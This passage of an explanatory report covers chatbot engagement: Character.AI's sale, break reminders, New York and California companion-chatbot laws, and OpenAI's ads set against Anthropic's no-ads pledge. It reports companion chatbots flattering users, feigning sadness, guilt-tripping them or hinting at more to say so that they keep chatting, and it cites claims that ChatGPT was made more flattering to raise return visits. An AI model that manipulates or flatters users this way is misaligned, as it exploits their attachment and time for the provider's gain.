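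The buyer won't receive under-18s' accounts or data, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). This makes it slightly harder to return to the old business, since the new owner can't switch open-ended chat back on for existing teenage users. But the owner could still accept new ones, and the accounts of teenagers wrongly classified as adults will presumably transfer too.

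The announcement also says the buyer is committed to Character.AI's safety standards. State attorneys general wanted a firmer commitment, and had told the bankruptcy court that any sale needed to address child safety, age checks and privacy. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, reports that 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for a buyer, and that the standard contract the company offered to bidders in November included none of them.

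The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December and could still attach conditions. If it doesn't, the new owner's main reasons to keep the ban will be laws such as New York's ban on companion features for minors and the threat of more lawsuits. The new owner paid for a platform with 21 million user accounts and will have to make money from them.

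## Break reminders and the laws that restrain chatbots

Character.AI's ban applied only to minors. OpenAI chose a much milder measure against long ChatGPT sessions and applied it to adults too.

On 4 August 2025, OpenAI began showing a pop-up during long sessions. It is titled "Just checking in" and reads, "You've been chatting a while — is this a good time for a break?" The two buttons are "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Neither label mentions stopping, and a user can continue with one tap, so the reminder is a soft limit.

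OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), which announced the reminder, doesn't define a long session or give any figure for the effect on use. OpenAI promised to keep tuning when and how the reminders appear so that they "feel natural and helpful", which is a different aim from getting people to stop. A pop-up that users barely notice may feel more natural than one that ends their sessions. Because the post set no threshold, OpenAI could double the time before the reminder appears without breaking any promise in the post.

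ChatGPT's break reminder probably has a small effect, by a rough estimate. In the GoalKeeper experiment on phone limits, 92% of participants tapped the button to continue when a warning appeared, even though they had set the limits themselves. If ChatGPT's users responded the same way, and one session in 20 was long enough to trigger the reminder, it would cut short one session in 250. The percentage reduction in time spent might be somewhat larger, since those sessions would have been long.

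### What happens when chatbots carry warnings or obstacles

The nearest evidence from chatbots is *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026), which tested warnings about chatbots' replies rather than about time spent using them. The study used a browser extension that has a second AI model check each reply from ChatGPT or Claude for 14 kinds of problem, including flattery, overconfidence and claims to have human feelings. A small colored label then appears under the reply, and users can click it for an explanation or ignore it.

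The researchers recruited 45 American adults who said they used chatbots for at least an hour a day. In the first week, the extension checked replies without showing the results, and in the second, it showed participants the labels. Nearly all of them reported becoming more aware of possible harms, but awareness alone didn't necessarily lead to visible changes in behavior.

Participants didn't chat less, either. The extension logged 3,171 exchanges in the first week and 3,503 in the second, a rise of about 10%. The study had no control group, so the labels may have had nothing to do with the increase. Participants could also earn up to $40 for rating the warnings they saw, which may have led some of them to keep chatting. The result is a reason to doubt that telling people about a problem will reduce their use, though the extension wasn't meant to do that.

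The second model found a problem in 44% of replies during the second week. People tend to stop noticing warnings that appear so often. Elangovan and colleagues cite earlier research in which people paid less attention to warnings that were repeated or poorly matched to what they were doing. A break reminder appears less often, but its wording stays the same whether the user is finishing a tax return or has been talking to a fictional boyfriend for hours.

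Obstacles are harder to ignore than reminders. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with six deliberately awkward ones by having 24 people do short writing tasks. One chatbot hid its reply unless the user held down four keys at once. Another required a prompt of at least 20 words and kept its reply to about half the prompt's length. A third answered only with questions.

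All six designs made the tasks longer and more laborious, and left people feeling that the writing was more their own. Chen and Gero wanted to keep people involved in their work, not to discourage them from using the chatbot, so the extra time wasn't a failure. But it shows that an obstacle can lengthen a session while making people less dependent on the chatbot's words, so a provider that judged these designs by time spent would misunderstand their effects.

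The researchers also considered making people wait a long time for each reply. They dropped the idea because it seemed out of proportion to a short exchange and might feel like a punishment, though they thought such delays could suit a product that people want help leaving. A companion app used late at night might be a better place to try them than a writing assistant.

A notice that a companion isn't human could also take away some of the comfort that a user with few friends gets from feeling heard, without giving them anyone else to talk to. And it could arrive while the user is describing a crisis.

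This argument is plausible, but it is based on how companion chat seems to help, not on a measured effect of the notices. Many users already know they are talking to software and may dismiss the notice. Others, like some of the people who lost touch with reality while using ChatGPT, might benefit from the reminder. A provider could test this by varying the notice's wording and timing and asking users the next day how they feel.

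### The first two laws

New York and California were the first states to require such notices. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* explains how New York's 2025 law differs from California's SB 243.

| | New York's 2025 law | California's SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 5 November 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| Chatbots covered | Those that simulate a lasting relationship by remembering past chats, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters | Those that respond in a human-like way and can meet a user's social needs |
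| Notice that the chatbot isn't human | For everyone, at the start of each session and at least every three hours | For everyone, with no duty to repeat it to adults; at least every three hours for known minors |
| Reminder to take a break | None | At least every three hours for known minors |
| Suicide and self-harm | Company must detect signs of risk and refer users to crisis services | Similar, and the company must publish its protocol |
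| Annual reports | None | From 1 July 2027 |
| Penalty | Up to $15,000 a day, sought by the attorney general | Injured people can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

New York presented its notice partly as a way to reduce use. The state's announcement, republished in Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State*, listed it under "Interrupt extended use". But the notice recurs every three hours, and Character.AI's users spent less than half that time on the platform on an average day, so a typical user would never see the recurring notice. Character.AI was already voluntarily reminding users after one hour, sooner than either state required.

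The annual reports California requires from chatbot companies won't show whether break reminders work. According to Morrison Foerster, the reports will cover matters such as how often a company referred users to crisis services. Companies won't have to report how many minors saw a break reminder or how many then stopped chatting.

The maximum penalty in New York is about $5.5 million for a full year of violations. That is slightly more than Character.AI's revenue in its best month, so it could have hurt a company of that size, but it would mean little to OpenAI or Google. California's penalty has no daily cap and doesn't depend on a state official having time to enforce it. If 10,000 people could each show that one violation had injured them, the company would owe at least $10 million. However, it would be difficult to prove that a missing break reminder caused an injury.

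New York's definition of a companion chatbot may affect products more than its required notice does. A chatbot seems to need all three traits in the definition to count as a companion, so a company could avoid the law by removing one of them. The easiest to remove might be asking unprompted questions about people's feelings, and removing it would be a more useful change than adding the notice.

### New York's second law

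In 2026, New York went much further with bill S9051B. The legislature passed it unanimously in June, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) reports that the State Senate's website lists it as chapter 368. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

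New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) covers any generative AI system that people can talk to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". That includes ChatGPT and other general-purpose chatbots, even if no one markets them as companions. It exempts systems that businesses use internally. It also exempts chatbots offered only for customer service, or only for research, technical help or efficiency, if they can't talk about anything else.

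The law lists 12 categories of "unsafe" features. Several deal with dangerous content, such as encouragement of self-harm, sexually explicit material and advice to keep secrets from trusted adults. Another lets the attorney general add other features that simulate companionship. The categories below relate most directly to how attached a user becomes. Each has an invented example of what it would probably prevent.

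| Barred for minors | Example |
|---|---|
| Suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or has emotions | "I felt sad while you were gone" |
| Claiming a personal or professional relationship, or authority over the user | Presenting itself as the user's girlfriend or therapist |
| Emotional appeals and personal opinions | Pleading with the user to stay |
| Flattery or sycophancy | Calling a weak essay brilliant |
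| Unprompted questions about the user's emotions | Asking whether the user is lonely in the middle of a maths problem |
| Using health or personal details from an earlier session, or from more than 12 hours before | Bringing up last week's argument with a parent |
| Optimizing for engagement in a way that overrides safety guardrails | Continuing a role-play that the company's safety rules would have ended |

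A company may not provide these features to a minor, or to anyone whose age it hasn't checked, so every user in New York gets the restricted version until a check identifies them as an adult. Users can't pass the check by declaring that they are over 18. The company must offer more than one method of checking age, including at least one that doesn't rely on government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the company. It must delete the information afterwards unless another law requires the company to keep it.

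The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, along with damages, any profits from the violation, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it. The text doesn't define what counts as one violation. A company might owe $25,000 for flattering every teenager in New York if a court counted each feature as a violation, but 1,000 flattering replies could cost it $25 million if the court counted each reply.

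### Objections and replies

Some of the law's terms are hard to apply. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, told reporters that it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) gives the forum's example of a chatbot that tells a child it is proud of them for confiding in it. That could be kind encouragement or illegal flattery.

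The experiment with warning labels gives some idea of how much people might disagree. To test their system, Elangovan and colleagues labelled the problems in 100 conversations and had another person label them independently. The two sets of labels agreed on whether a conversation contained any problem in 71% of cases, and on exactly which kinds in 45%. Those figures cover all 14 kinds of problem, not just flattery, but they suggest that a company and a prosecutor could read the same chat and disagree in good faith.

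The law also applies to features that produce a barred reply "at any point", so a single mistake might violate it. If a chatbot flattered a minor in one reply out of 10,000, it would make 100 mistakes in a million replies, with a maximum penalty of $2.5 million if each is a violation. California's newer chatbot law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, is less strict. It generally requires "reasonable measures" and adds risk assessments and independent audits, Brinsa explains.

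New York's attorney general can answer part of this objection by writing regulations, which the law allows, and by not suing over isolated slips. But companies may have to wait for that guidance, and LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, notes how little time they have to prepare. A rule without a precise threshold also has an advantage. A company can comply with a three-hour interval by showing a message at two hours and 59 minutes, but a cautious company will stay well clear of sycophancy because it can't tell exactly how much the law permits.

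Age checks worry people who have no interest in companion chat. Before New York's law was signed, Ambrose (2026) argued against requiring them for all users. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose's report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, instead proposed letting parents mark a device as a child's when they set it up, so that apps and websites could recognize the child without collecting more personal data.

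This is less intrusive and could work well for families who used it. But it depends on parents, and TikTok's own research found that many didn't know its parental controls existed. New York's law protects children whose parents do nothing. Its anonymity and deletion rules also limit the loss of privacy, and it doesn't strictly require age checks, because a company could give everyone the restricted version. But the company would then have to withhold long-term personal memory from adults too, and many of them would miss it, so most companies will probably prefer to check ages.

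Ambrose also advises legislators not to regulate time limits or "scapegoat" sycophancy, and would leave limits on use to parental controls. The evidence on sycophancy partly supports this advice, since moderate flattery may do little harm in a conversation about a savings account. The advice is less convincing for personal quarrels, where agreeable chatbots made adults less willing to repair their relationships.

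According to Brinsa, Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, says the law's vague language raises First Amendment concerns. The ban on "personal opinions" looks especially vulnerable, because it applies even when a teenager asks for an opinion. A 16-year-old who wants to know which of two poems is better may get a list of their features instead of an answer. The law describes its targets as design features, so the state can argue that it is regulating a product and not speech, though many of those features consist of things the chatbot writes. If a court struck down one category, the rest of the law could survive, because its parts are severable.

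Critics also fear that minors will lose useful help. In May, the Business Council of New York State warned that the bill would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools, Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports. That warning concerned an earlier version of the bill, which legislators amended in June. Tech:NYC has since said that companies may have to restrict tutoring, homework help and coding assistants.

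The final text doesn't appear to ban homework help outright, and a chatbot can explain algebra without flattering anyone. But a chatbot that calls itself a student's tutor might be claiming a professional relationship, and the exemption for research and technical help won't cover a chatbot that can also chat about football. Some companies may decide not to serve teenagers in New York because of these risks.

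The memory rule has clearer drawbacks. In another example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a child mentions a peanut allergy and returns the next day to ask about a candy bar that contains peanuts. The law has no exception for safety, so it may prevent the chatbot from using what it learned to warn the child. The same problem could arise with a teenager who mentions suicide one evening and asks about painkillers the next. New York's 2025 law requires a companion chatbot to detect signs of suicidal thoughts, but under the new law it may have to do so without using the previous day's conversation. An exception for urgent health risks would solve much of this without helping a company make its chatbot more endearing.

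Supporters mostly answer by citing the harm the law is meant to prevent. At the signing, Hochul shared a letter from a mother whose 16-year-old son had died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, LaCasse reports. Her office also cited a Common Sense Media survey in which 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month (Gioino, 2026, *'As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action'*). The sponsor's memo describes chatbots that pretend to be sad when young users neglect them, using guilt to prolong the conversation. The audit of companion apps' goodbyes also found this tactic.

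These are good reasons to restrict emotional manipulation, but not to make a chatbot forget a user's allergy. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigned for the bill, praised legislators for refusing to "let Big Tech write the rules". Companies have a financial interest in exaggerating the cost of compliance, but the Future of Privacy Forum's examples have to be judged against the bill's text, and by that test they look sound.

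### Which duties change the product

The three laws impose quite different kinds of duty.

| Duty | Law | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot isn't human | New York 2025 and SB 243 | Adds a message |
| Break reminder for known minors | SB 243 | Adds a message |
| Referral to crisis services | New York 2025 and SB 243 | Changes what happens in an emergency |
| No flattery, emotional appeals or claimed relationships | New York 2026 | Changes everyday replies |
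| No use of old personal disclosures | New York 2026 | Changes what the chatbot can draw on |
| No engagement optimization that overrides guardrails | New York 2026 | Depends on the company's guardrails |

A company can add a message and leave the rest of its product alone, as TikTok did when it put a passcode prompt over an unchanged feed. A ban on relationship features affects every conversation, and users can't dismiss it. In the experiment at Agnes AI, users chatted about a fifth less with a neutral persona than with a warm one. New York's law doesn't forbid a warm tone, and teenagers may respond differently from Agnes's users, so the law may not have the same effect. But the result suggests that the law could reduce use by far more than a reminder would.

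The clause on engagement is weaker than it sounds. It lets a company optimize for engagement as long as the result doesn't override its safety guardrails. The law directly bars certain harmful content, but otherwise a company largely decides what its guardrails are. The clause therefore doesn't restrict six-hour conversations unless the company's own guardrails do.

The law also doesn't seem to cover the most effective tactic in the research on goodbyes, which is hinting that the chatbot has one more thing to say. Pleading, guilt and claims to exist only for the user would probably count as emotional appeals or claimed relationships, but the hint is neither. The attorney general could try to add hinting to the list by regulation, but would have to show that it simulates companionship or deceives minors.

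The law's effect on teenagers will also depend on the age checks. The law defines a covered minor as someone the company actually knows to be under 18. If a permitted method wrongly identifies a 15-year-old as an adult, the company can apparently give that teenager the unrestricted version without breaking the law. A provider that wants to keep its young users therefore has a reason to choose the most lenient method allowed. The law requires methods to guard reasonably against evasion, and the attorney general will have to decide in the rules how many mistakes are reasonable.

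## OpenAI's promise not to optimize for time spent

New York's law lets a company pursue engagement as long as its safeguards work. OpenAI voluntarily made a broader promise about ChatGPT and put it in writing shortly before it began selling ads.

### What OpenAI promised

In the August 2025 post that introduced ChatGPT's break reminder, OpenAI wrote that it judges the product less by time spent or clicks than by whether people did what they came for, and that less time in the product is often "a sign it worked". It said it also watches whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

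On 16 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads on ChatGPT's free tier and the $8-a-month Go plan. The company's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) set out five principles for the ads. Most concern the ads themselves, such as a promise that ads won't influence ChatGPT's answers. The fifth begins, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

This promise is firmer than the August statement, which said only that OpenAI cared more about something else. But it covers only one engagement metric, time spent. Suppose someone opens ChatGPT three times a week for ten minutes, and a new version gets them to open it every day for eight minutes. Their weekly total rises from 30 minutes to 56. A team that chose the new version because it brought people back more often could truthfully say that it hadn't optimized for time spent.

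OpenAI was trying to bring people back. The "Code Orange" memo, three months before the January promise, had set a target of increasing daily users by 5%. Platformer reported that ChatGPT's usage had been flat since the summer, while Google's Gemini had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October. In December, Altman told employees to delay work on ads and concentrate on ChatGPT, but OpenAI announced the ads the next month.

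The promise also doesn't define "optimize". It might mean only that OpenAI doesn't reward longer sessions when it trains its models. A company could do that and still use time spent to choose between finished versions, or reject any change that reduced time spent too much, as TikTok planned to do with its time limit.

### How quickly the ads grew

OpenAI began showing ads to adults in the United States on 9 February. Annualized revenue from the ads was $100 million by March and $1 billion by the end of August, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI's $1 billion ad run rate*. In October, The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reported that the platform had more than 100,000 advertisers, up from 20,000 in late August.

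An annualized rate projects recent revenue over a full year, so OpenAI hadn't yet earned $1 billion from ads. In April it had forecast $2.5 billion in ad revenue for 2026, according to The Daily Upside. Even if ads had earned money at August's rate since their launch, OpenAI would have needed about $480 million a month for the rest of the year to meet that forecast, nearly six times August's rate.

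Ads are still a small part of the business. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* puts OpenAI's total 2025 revenue at $20 billion, and the August rate is about 5% of that. But OpenAI is far behind its own target and preparing to sell shares to the public, so it has a reason to look for more places and occasions to show ads.

### What happened to the principles

When the ads launched, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) restated the five principles. The fifth no longer included the sentence about time spent and instead described how ads could help people discover products. The post ends with a list of what "will always remain true", which includes independent answers, private conversations and user control, but not time spent.

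OpenAI hasn't withdrawn the promise. The post refers readers to the earlier principles, and the January page still includes the original sentence. OpenAI may have thought the point didn't need repeating, but it left this promise out of those it chose to call permanent.

OpenAI has clearly loosened a different promise. In January and February, it said that ads couldn't appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (2026) reports that in April OpenAI stopped blocking ads by default in conversations about medical, legal and financial advice. By August, the rules on ads had changed four times in five months, while the launch post kept its original wording. OpenAI still refused ads for legal services then, but by 20 November its *Ad policies* (2026) allowed them from licensed professionals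 in the United States.

Some of this is reasonable. A person comparing dentists may welcome an ad for one, and OpenAI had said in February that it would expand as its safeguards improved. It also published the new rules, so journalists could compare them with the old ones. A decision to start optimizing for time spent would leave no such public record, because it would be carried out in training runs and A/B tests.

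One of OpenAI's current rules reduces its financial reward for a harmful kind of use. The company says it doesn't place ads in conversations where users show unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT or reveal loneliness, grief or relationship distress. If its software reliably recognizes these conversations, OpenAI pays for the computing and earns nothing from ads. But the same user may see an ad the next morning when asking for a recipe, so OpenAI can still earn money from their habit of returning.

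### OpenAI's evidence that it kept the promise

OpenAI has offered little evidence about time spent. In March, it reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" from the ads and said that people rarely dismissed them. In August, *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) said that OpenAI's measures of trust, relevance and overall experience had "remained strong". Neither statement included figures, and people can trust a product while using it more than they would like.

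OpenAI publishes some data on how people use ChatGPT. Its *Signals individual data* (2026) breaks messages down by topic, region and age group, but doesn't show how long sessions last. Its *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day than they had at the start and had doubled the number of different tasks they had tried.

OpenAI presents this as a success, and it may be one. People who discover that ChatGPT can fix a spreadsheet as well as write a letter will send it more messages, and this explains the growing range of tasks better than compulsive use does. But people would also send more messages if ChatGPT were becoming harder to stop using, and the data don't compare people who saw ads with people who didn't.

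In March, the blogger mathewsachin (2026) collected complaints that ChatGPT had started ending its answers with teasers, such as an offer to reveal "one trick used in studios". These teasers resemble the hint that kept people chatting longest in the research on companion apps' goodbyes. The complaints are anecdotes, and one came from a subscriber whose plan had no ads, so advertising doesn't directly explain the teasers. Two months later, OpenAI said its new default model asked fewer unnecessary follow-up questions.

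Advertisers will get better evidence about where their ads appear than users will get about OpenAI's promise. OpenAI is preparing trials in which two outside firms, DoubleVerify and IAS, assess whether ads appear in suitable conversations, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). It has announced no similar outside check on whether it optimizes for time spent.

### A researcher's objection

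Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years at OpenAI working on how it built and priced its models, resigned the day the ads launched. In a New York Times essay, which DT Next reprinted, she wrote that she didn't consider ads immoral and that the first ones would probably follow OpenAI's principles. But she worried that advertising would later give the company "strong incentives to override its own rules." She compared this with Facebook, which promised users a vote on its policies and then dropped the votes.

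Hitzig also argued that the erosion might already have begun. She wrote that OpenAI's principles rule out maximizing engagement just to sell more ads, but that the company reportedly optimized for daily active users anyway, probably by making ChatGPT more flattering. She cited press reports for this and didn't claim to have seen it herself. The reports describe events before ChatGPT had ads, which suggests that OpenAI had a motive to pursue return visits even without ads.

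Her proposed alternatives included a surcharge on businesses that use AI for valuable work, which would fund free access for everyone else. She also proposed a board with binding authority over how OpenAI uses conversations for advertising, which policy changes count as important, and what users are told about them. The board couldn't stop OpenAI from pursuing return visits, but it could have required the company to explain why a promise had disappeared from a list.

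The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) also argues for independent audits and for separating the teams that work on ads from those that shape the model's behavior. It notes that Altman called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" in 2024. OpenAI has at least separated the software, with one system writing the reply and another picking the ad, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). This should make it harder for an advertiser to influence an answer, but it wouldn't stop a manager from approving a new model because it brings people back more often.

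### What one more minute is worth

Hitzig's warning depends on how much OpenAI gains when people use ChatGPT more, which differs between its plans. To compare them using invented figures, suppose a user sends one message a minute and each reply costs the provider 0.2 cents in computing.

- **Advertising:** One reply in ten carries an ad, people click one ad in 100, and the advertiser pays $3 per click. That averages 0.3 cents per reply.
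- **Flat subscription:** The user pays $20 a month, however much they chat.
- **Pay-per-use:** The user pays 0.5 cents per reply.

| Revenue model | Profit from one more minute | Profit from ten more minutes a day for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | +0.1 cents | +30 cents |
| Flat subscription | −0.2 cents | −60 cents |
| Pay-per-use | +0.3 cents | +90 cents |

Longer conversations cost the provider of a subscription more, but they can still raise its profit if they reduce cancellations, which the table leaves out. Suppose a subscriber chats for 30 minutes a day, which costs the provider $1.80 a month and leaves it $18.20. If 4% of subscribers cancel each month, close to the ChatGPT figure given earlier, the average subscriber stays for 25 months and brings in $455 in profit. Ten more minutes a day reduces the monthly profit to $17.60. The provider breaks even if the extra use lowers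 cancellations to 3.87%, and if it lowers them to 3.5%, the profit per subscriber rises to $503.

A provider with flat-fee subscribers therefore does best when people visit often and briefly, which is roughly the pattern OpenAI said it watches for. When ChatGPT depended mainly on subscriptions, promising to ignore time spent cost OpenAI very little, because long sessions were expensive and return visits kept people paying.

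Advertising changes this, though perhaps not yet. Ad revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year from more than a billion weekly users is about $1 per user per year. The figure is higher for people who see ads, because the user count includes subscribers on ad-free plans and people in countries without ads. At 0.2 cents per reply, a dollar pays for 500 replies, or about ten a week. If free users send many more than that, OpenAI may still lose money on their extra minutes.

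The temptation will grow as ads become more valuable or computing becomes cheaper. In the example, doubling the price of a click to $6 would quadruple the profit from another minute, from 0.1 cents to 0.4. OpenAI made its promise when keeping it meant giving up little profit, so its conduct in 2026 is weak evidence of what it will do when each extra minute is clearly profitable.

Advertisers also don't value every minute equally. By August, most ChatGPT campaigns paid for clicks or for outcomes such as a purchase. A long conversation about philosophy might earn nothing, while a three-minute question about mattresses could earn several dollars. This rewards OpenAI more for getting people to bring it more of their shopping decisions than for keeping them talking. Newer formats depend more directly on the number of prompts. *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) reports that OpenAI is testing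 ads that appear while ChatGPT processes a request.

The Go plan combines the two motives, because its customers pay a flat fee and also see ads. OpenAI gains if they renew and if they click on ads.

Pay-per-use pricing, which OpenAI uses for developers, gives the provider the most obvious reason to want more usage. It also gives the customer a reason to stop, since every reply adds to the bill. Ichihashi and Kim's finding that charging users can remove the motive for addictive design doesn't apply here, because the price in their model doesn't depend on time spent.

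### The argument that ads pay for access

OpenAI's main defence of advertising is that it lets people who can't afford a subscription use better models with fewer restrictions. Altman made this argument after Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, used the Super Bowl to mock ads in chatbots. According to AIChief, he wrote that more people in Texas used ChatGPT for free than used Claude in the entire United States.

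It's a serious argument. The best plans from the leading companies cost $200 or more a month, and a student who can't pay may be better off with ads than with a weaker model. Experiments in *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) found that people on free plans preferred a version with ads, while paying subscribers preferred to keep paying. Hitzig also accepts that ad revenue can widen access.

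OpenAI also lets free users turn off ads if they accept fewer messages a day. Someone who wants to use ChatGPT less might prefer this option, though OpenAI doesn't offer it for that purpose.

The technology analyst Benedict Evans, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that ads partly cover the cost of serving the 90% or more of users who don't pay, but also let OpenAI give those people its most powerful models "in the hope that this will deepen their engagement". Ads can serve both purposes, because people use a model more when it is more useful. But the need to pay for access doesn't explain why OpenAI would have to pursue engagement beyond what usefulness brings. It could show ads to people who come back for good answers and still reject a version of ChatGPT that uses flattery to bring them back.

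Hitzig's surcharge would fund access without ads, but one company would struggle to adopt it alone. Its business customers could move to a rival that didn't charge them for other people's free accounts. The telephone and electricity charges she offers as models avoid this problem because governments require them.

### Anthropic's pledge to keep Claude free of ads

Anthropic took the opposite position in February 2026. Its *Claude is a space to think* pledges that users won't see sponsored links beside their conversations, and that advertisers won't influence Claude's answers or pay for product placements in them. The Super Bowl campaign that annoyed Altman used the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude."

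Anthropic gives several reasons for keeping ads out of Claude. People tell chatbots things they wouldn't type into a search engine, and an appreciable share of conversations with Claude are sensitive or deeply personal. If a user mentions trouble sleeping, a company that sells ads has a reason to make its assistant look for a product to recommend as well as for the cause. Anthropic argues that even ads kept separate from the answers would create an incentive to increase both the time people spend with Claude and how often they return. OpenAI's promise covers time spent but not how often people return.

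Anthropic also says that advertising tends to expand once a company introduces it, and to blur boundaries that were clear at the start. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has an interest in saying so, but OpenAI did loosen its rules on medical, legal and financial conversations within months.

The pledge to keep ads out of Claude is easier to check than OpenAI's promise not to optimize for time spent. Anyone can open Claude and see whether it shows ads, and a single screenshot would expose a reversal. Paid recommendations hidden in the answers would be much harder to find, though advertisers and employees would know about them.

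Nothing in the pledge makes it binding. Anthropic says that if it needs to revisit the approach, it will be "transparent about our reasons". Reversing the pledge would mostly embarrass the company, and perhaps lose it subscribers who had chosen Claude because it had no ads. The Super Bowl campaign would make the embarrassment worse, since journalists and rivals would replay it the day Claude showed its first ad. But a company short of money could decide to accept a brief period of bad publicity.

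For now, Anthropic doesn't give up much by keeping its pledge. At ChatGPT's rate of about $1 a year per weekly user, a chatbot with 50 million weekly users would forgo roughly $50 million a year. Anthropic earns its money from subscriptions and business contracts, and Hitzig notes that Claude has a small fraction of ChatGPT's users. The sacrifice would become significant if Claude gained hundreds of millions of users who didn't pay.

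Anthropic overstates what the absence of ads achieves when it writes that "Claude's only incentive is to give a helpful answer". The subscription example applies to Anthropic as much as to OpenAI. Someone who opens Claude every morning is less likely to cancel, and a free user with the same habit is more likely to start paying. A heavy user may also move to a more expensive plan to get more messages. Business contracts weaken the link between usage and revenue, because an employer decides whether to renew and has little reason to pay for idle chat. But the employer may still look at how many of its staff use the product.

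The pledge doesn't say that Anthropic will refrain from optimizing for frequent visits, which subscriptions give it no reason to discourage.

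## How outsiders can check whether a feature reduces use

Most claims about self-limiting features are as hard for outsiders to check as OpenAI's promise not to optimize for time spent. The company making the claim has the data and chooses which figures to publish, while its critics rely on what they have learned from lawsuits.

### A test that would settle most disputes

A company could settle many of these arguments with one experiment. It would withhold the feature from a randomly chosen group of users for six months to a year, so that slow effects have time to appear. Comparing people who chose a limit with people who didn't could not replace this experiment, as the Paf betting trial showed.

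The company would also name its main outcome before the test began. If it tracks 20 unrelated outcomes and the feature affects none of them, it still has a 64% chance of finding at least one "statistically significant" result by luck. It could then publish that one.

A good test of the feature would report results for the heaviest users as well as the average user, and would group people by how much they used the product before the test. Grouping them by their use during the test would bias the comparison, because heavy users whose use the feature reduced a lot would no longer count as heavy users.

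Finally, the company would measure how much use moved elsewhere, as some use did in the 2020 phone experiment. A social network's own records don't show this, so the company would have to ask some people in both groups to share the screen-time totals that their phones already keep.

A test with a holdout group can make a feature seem less effective than it is. If the feature gets half of a teenager's friends to log off at 10 pm, and that teenager is in the holdout group, he or she has less to look at and may log off too. Assigning whole schools or towns to each version would reduce this problem, but the test would then need more people.

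Some parents would object to withholding a protective feature from any teenager. Their objection is strong once the feature is known to work but weak before then, and the holdout group can be very small.

### How many people the test needs

The standard formula for the number of people in each group is:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*² ÷ *δ*²

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of daily use, and *δ* is the change the researchers want to detect. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% when the feature does nothing, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a change of size *δ*. Suppose *σ* is 90 minutes.

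| Change in daily use | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 1.5 minutes | About 56,000 |
| 5 minutes | About 5,100 |
| 10 minutes | About 1,300 |
| 15 minutes | About 560 |

The first row shows the size of the reduction TikTok measured from its default limit for teenagers. A platform with 100 million users can easily detect a reduction of that size. If everyone else has the feature, the platform needs to withhold it from only about 28,000 people, or 0.03% of users. The 2020 phone experiment was large for an independent study, but it had 1,933 participants in total.

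Researchers can reduce the number of participants they need by adjusting for how much each person used the product beforehand. If earlier and later use have a correlation of 0.8, detecting a 1.5-minute change takes about 20,000 people per group, 64% fewer than without the adjustment. That is still more than most academic budgets can cover.

Independent studies are more likely to detect a reduction if they recruit heavy users. Suppose the average reduction of 1.5 minutes came entirely from the heaviest tenth of users, who each cut back by 15 minutes. A study of only those people would need about 560 in each group, if their use varied as much as that of users overall.

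A smaller study can also refute an exaggerated claim. With 1,300 people per group, the margin of error would be about seven minutes either way. If researchers found no change, they couldn't rule out a two-minute reduction, but they could reject a company's claim of a 20-minute reduction.

### What outsiders can test by themselves

Researchers can study a chatbot's replies much more easily than its users' habits, because they can generate as many replies as they need. The audit of companion apps used 200 goodbyes per app, enough to estimate Character.AI's rate of manipulative replies to within about six percentage points. The comparison of 102 models for sycophancy also needed no help from the companies.

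| Question | What an outsider needs |
|---|---|
| Does a reminder appear, and how easily can a user dismiss it? | A test account |
| How often does a chatbot flatter users or plead with them to stay? | Scripted conversations |
| Does the feature reduce use? | The company's randomized test, or a large independent one |
| What loss of use would have blocked the launch? | Internal documents |
| What do staff bonuses reward? | Internal documents, or public filings for top executives |

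Outsiders could also repeat the tests every month to see whether a restraint lasts. If an update made a chatbot more flattering, its score would get worse, even if the company didn't announce the change.

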